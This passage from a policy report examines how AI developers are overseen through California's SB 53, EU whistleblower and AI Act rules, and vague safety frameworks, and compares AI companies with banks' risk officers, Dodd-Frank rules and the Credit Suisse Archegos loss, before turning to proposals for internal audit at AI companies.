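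Other staff have less protection. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger may fall outside the definition. California's older whistleblower law still protects the engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but might not for reporting a serious risk that the company's framework allowed. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. The section also leaves out contractors, since it protects "employees".

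The EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and can cover public disclosure if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. Because it protects reports of breaches of EU law, a danger that breaks no rule is harder to report. Its value to someone employed in San Francisco is also uncertain.

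Staff who want to warn the public directly therefore still rely mostly on company promises. Companies that signed the Code agreed to foster a culture in which people can challenge decisions about risk, and the Code lists yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy as one sign of such a culture. A company can send those reminders while its managers quietly stop inviting a critic to meetings.

### Can a company be held to a standard it wrote itself?

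Under SB 53, a company with a careful framework takes on more legal risk than one with a weak framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law's minimum is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

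In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the approach. They argue that AI changes so fast that detailed rules might lock in ineffective methods, while waiting for better evidence could leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies use their expertise to design safeguards and produces evidence for later laws. Singer and colleagues agree that California needs more outside evaluation and better information about serious incidents. Some people who worked on the report have since joined AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for example, is now at Anthropic.

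The argument is reasonable for a first law, but only if the "verify" part follows. In the invented breach, an outside auditor with access to the test records would find the missing two weeks in an afternoon. Currently, California would learn of the breach only if someone reported it.

OpenAI has also asked for a stronger standard. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it proposed that California require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he also thought the proposed protections might be necessary. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would limit the burden on startups if it applied to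 the new duties.

### Have published policies become vaguer?

A company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to replace numbers with words like "appropriate". Unclear wording helped OpenAI in its dispute with the Midas Project, because the sentence at issue had two possible readings and OpenAI could claim to have followed the framework. Its threshold for Critical cybersecurity models is also open to interpretation. Johnston told Nolan, for a July 2026 Fortune article, that it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face met the requirement to exploit flaws "of all severity levels".

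The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published or updated "fuller frameworks" as American and European deadlines approached. But these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who decides.

Two well-known cases of companies weakening their safety policies do not show whether the laws were to blame. In April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI dropped its rule that a model had to rate medium or lower, with safeguards, before release. In February 2026, after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause, but it cited its competitors as the reason. No published study appears to compare the same companies' frameworks before and after the law and try to separate the law's effect from that of competition.

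A company can also limit its legal risk by keeping its more ambitious promises outside the document that SB 53 requires it to follow. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to both documents.

Regulators can reduce the incentive to write vague frameworks by setting minimum contents. For example, they could require each framework to name the person who approves a release, the evidence that person must see, and the result that would stop the launch. The EU's Code already does some of this, and New York's new office may be able to do so through its rules. California would probably need another law.

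### Whether regulators know enough

The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute has about three times as many technical staff. A unit this small will struggle to test every major model properly. Brando Benifei, who helped write the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

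The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, and it can ask companies for evidence it could not produce itself. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised also takes less expertise than deciding whether those tests were good enough. For example, a lawyer can establish that testing planned for four weeks lasted only two, but judging whether four weeks would have been enough takes an expert with skills the company would probably hire for.

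## Banks: internal risk officers whose independence the law requires

A large American bank pays a chief risk officer to restrain its traders, including those who bring in the most money. The head of a responsible-AI team has much the same problem, but federal rules govern whom the bank's risk officer reports to and how the bank may set the officer's pay. Banks also publish accounts and have daily share prices, so researchers can examine whether a stronger internal check goes with smaller losses. They have not measured this for responsible-AI teams.

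Traders often have a reason to take hidden risks. A bet might earn a steady profit for five years and then lose ten times as much in a week. By then the trader has collected five bonuses, and the bank bears the loss. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) argue that outsiders cannot fully prevent such bets. Lenders who expect a government rescue have little reason to watch the bank closely, and a large bank is so complex that outsiders struggle to tell whether a profit came from skill or luck.

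### Three lines and a direct route to the board

Most banks divide risk control according to the "three lines" model. Business units take risks and are responsible for managing them. A separate risk department supports the business units but also monitors and challenges them. Internal auditors check whether the business units and the risk department are doing their jobs, and report to the board of directors.

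Schuett (2022) writes in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that the model's origins are unclear, but that international banking supervisors suggested something similar in 1999. The model became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of those at financial institutions said their institution had adopted it.

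Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the chief risk officer tells directors how much risk the company is taking, while the head of internal audit tells them how far they can trust that report.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed in response to the crisis, made part of this structure compulsory in the United States. Banks with at least $50 billion in assets had to appoint a chief risk officer. Those with at least $10 billion needed a board risk committee, until Congress raised that threshold to $50 billion in 2018. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the chief risk officer must report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. The officer's pay must also be consistent with an objective assessment of the bank's risks, so a bonus tied to trading profits would be hard to justify. At the largest banks, the Code requires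 the committee to be independent, deal only with risk, and receive reports from the officer at least quarterly.

In the medicine chatbot example, a double reporting line would have let the head of the reviewers tell directors about the dangerous doses without the chief executive's permission. The directors could then have insisted on the four-week delay. But the right to report doesn't include the power to block a release, so the chatbot would still have come out on schedule if the directors had done nothing.

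### Stronger risk departments and smaller losses

Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 listed American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used company filings from 1994 to 2009 to score each group's risk function on six points:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
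- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

They combined these into an index that measures the risk officer's status as well as whether the bank has one. The distinction matters because every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, or someone in an equivalent job, by 2008, but in 2009 that officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of them.

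Their main measure of extreme risk is "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better stock returns. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index, roughly the gap between an average bank and one that outscores five in six of its peers, had about 11% less tail risk. Its return on assets was higher by 89% of the sample average, a figure that is probably so large because banks earned little in those years. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against reading too much into the size of these differences or applying them to calmer times.

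Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the average bank's shares fell 4.7% on its worst days. The same step up the index was associated with a smaller fall, of about 4.4% in one analysis and 4.1% in another that compared each bank with itself over time. The reduction is useful but leaves most of the risk in place.

Banks with higher scores seemed to hold fewer of the mortgage-backed securities at the centre of the crisis, but the link was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli controlled more fully for bank size.

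### Would careful banks have been careful anyway?

A cautious bank might avoid dangerous trades and also hire a powerful risk officer, without the officer causing the caution. Some evidence fits this explanation. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions in the following years, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. They seem to have kept their appetite for risk and their weak controls.

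Comparing each bank with itself removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but not the effect of a change in attitude, such as when a new chief executive cuts risk and promotes the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's score from 2001 onwards using how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. They reasoned that other banks' decisions should not reflect that bank's own appetite for risk. Banks with higher predicted scores still had lower tail risk.

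This method works only if nothing else about banks of a similar size affected their later risk. That may not hold, because a 1999 law let banks expand into new businesses, which could have changed both their controls and their risks. In their *Journal of Finance* study, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) conclude only that changing attitudes cannot explain the whole link.

Dodd-Frank offered a more direct test because it forced some banks to add risk officers and risk committees. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 and compared those that had to change with those that already met the requirements. Risk fell after the law passed, but it fell no more at banks that had to add a committee than at the others. There was weak evidence that adding a chief risk officer increased risk.

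The researchers also tried comparing banks just above and just below the size thresholds. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2023) later acknowledged that too few banks were close to $50 billion to make this comparison for chief risk officers. So the evidence is better for committees than for officers, and we can learn little from it about giant trading banks.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing the risk function had, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether a committee or officer existed. A bank can comply with the law by hiring a risk officer whom the traders ignore, which would be another case of decoupling. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite research suggesting that banks took more risk after hiring a chief risk officer, perhaps because the appointment made managers feel they had already been responsible.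 Another study they cite found that bank shares did better in the crisis where the risk officer reported to the board, but that having a risk committee made no difference. A law that only required AI companies to give someone a similar job title might achieve very little.

### How Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion

Credit Suisse had the separate departments that the three lines model calls for, but still lost about $5.5 billion when one client, Archegos, collapsed in March 2021. Archegos invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, draws on more than 80 interviews and 10 million documents. The bank hired the firm, but the report is unflattering, and British and American regulators also criticised how the bank had run the business, according to *Only regulators can clear up Credit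 Suisse’s Archegos mess*.

The division that served Archegos had its own risk unit, while an independent department, Credit Risk Management, set limits on how much the bank could lose if the client failed. Archegos made much of its investment through swaps, contracts that gave it the gains and losses on shares without owning them. It had to leave collateral with the bank in case it could not pay its losses.

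In 2019 Archegos asked for lower collateral requirements, saying that another bank offered better terms. Credit Suisse cut the requirement on swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. The collateral did not rise with the share price, so if the shares doubled in value, it would cover less than 4% of the position. Credit Suisse kept the right to demand more when Archegos's holdings in a company became too large to sell quickly. They regularly did, but the business never demanded more, apparently because it feared upsetting the client.

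The independent department also gave way. In its November 2019 review, it kept Archegos's credit rating unchanged and recommended more than doubling the exposure limit, although the client's net assets had fallen by 40%. Three months later the head of the division's own risk unit died. The successor had handled Archegos for several years in a sales and marketing role, and became the bank's main contact with the client.

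Archegos then broke its limits repeatedly. A risk committee discussed the client in September 2020 and again in March 2021, but nobody escalated the problem. Hetzner (2021) reported in *Credit Suisse report into $5.5 billion Archegos loss* that senior management did not know the size of the exposure until the collapse. Days before the collapse, the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos*.

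Paul, Weiss found no fraud and no missing control system. Some employees had raised concerns, and the bank's systems had identified the danger, but staff in both the business and the risk department "systematically ignored" it. A written limit was also weaker than the veto in the invented launch, because Archegos could exceed a limit and stay above it without anyone formally overruling the risk department.

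Credit Suisse removed nine executives, punished 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay, just over 1% of its Archegos loss. The failure shows that a separate reporting line cannot make up for risk staff who are unwilling to confront a profitable client. It is poor evidence that risk departments are useless, because other banks that dealt with Archegos lost far less.

### Schuett's plan for AI companies

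Schuett's 2022 paper assigns the three lines to people in an AI company.

| Line | Task | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| First | Build products and manage their risks | Research leads and product managers, up to the executive in charge of research or products |
| Second | Advise and challenge them | Risk, legal and compliance teams, with a chief risk officer accountable for the process |
| Third | Check that the other two lines work, and tell the board | Internal auditors |

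Responsible-AI teams do not fit neatly into this table. Schuett observes that safety, ethics and policy teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and suggests that companies should generally avoid giving them the second line's duties. The alternative is to expand the role of the existing risk department, which at big technology companies focuses mostly on lawsuits and reputation. That would put the work in a more established department, but possibly one that knows less about AI.

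In the 2023 paper, Schuett makes a fuller case for internal audit. Auditors could look for dangerous abilities that a company has not tested for, and check whether it follows its own safety framework. They could also receive reports from employees who are afraid to go to their managers. Such auditors at Google could have compared the reviewers' original recommendation on Bard with the version that reached senior leaders.

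Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examine some of the practical choices in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Auditing a model's abilities requires scarce experts and can delay a release. Auditing who approves launches and how executives override advice is cheaper and stays useful for longer, because those arrangements change less often than models do. They favour a head of audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists.

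Schuett acknowledges that internal audit would slow decisions and that senior managers might capture the auditors. Few people know both AI and auditing. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. The evidence on internal audit is somewhat better, but one of the cited studies surveyed only 37 heads of audit in Germany and measured how much managers *thought* risk had fallen.

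AI developers have only partly adopted the three lines. In 2022 Schuett found that big technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet had internal auditors, who often neglected AI's risks to society, while smaller AI laboratories usually had none. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' overall governance or their compliance with their safety frameworks. Microsoft's framework of February 2026 provides for internal audit, and companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice agreed to have auditors or outsiders check their risk management. Neither step establishes all three lines, though a developer could have gone further in 2026 without announcing it. If Anthropic completes its planned share sale, it will probably need internal auditors, since they are standard at listed companies, but they traditionally focus on finance.

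### What banks have that AI companies lack

A bank's risk officer can express most dangers in money. Credit Suisse could calculate what it might lose if Archegos failed and see that the amount exceeded the client's limit. Banks can also draw on decades of defaults and market crashes for these estimates. AI reviewers have little comparable history, and as Schuett notes, they often have to rely on forecasts.

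The largest American banks also have government examiners working on their premises, and unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, these examiners don't need an invitation. AI companies also move faster than banks. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three releases.

The most important difference between banks and AI companies may be who bears the losses. Archegos cost Credit Suisse's own shareholders $5.5 billion, so a risk officer who protected the bank would have prevented most of the harm. In the medicine chatbot example, outsiders would bear nearly all of the loss, so a risk officer whose only duty was to protect the company would honestly recommend the launch. If lawmakers copied the bank rule for AI, they would also have to make the officer responsible for harm to people outside the company.
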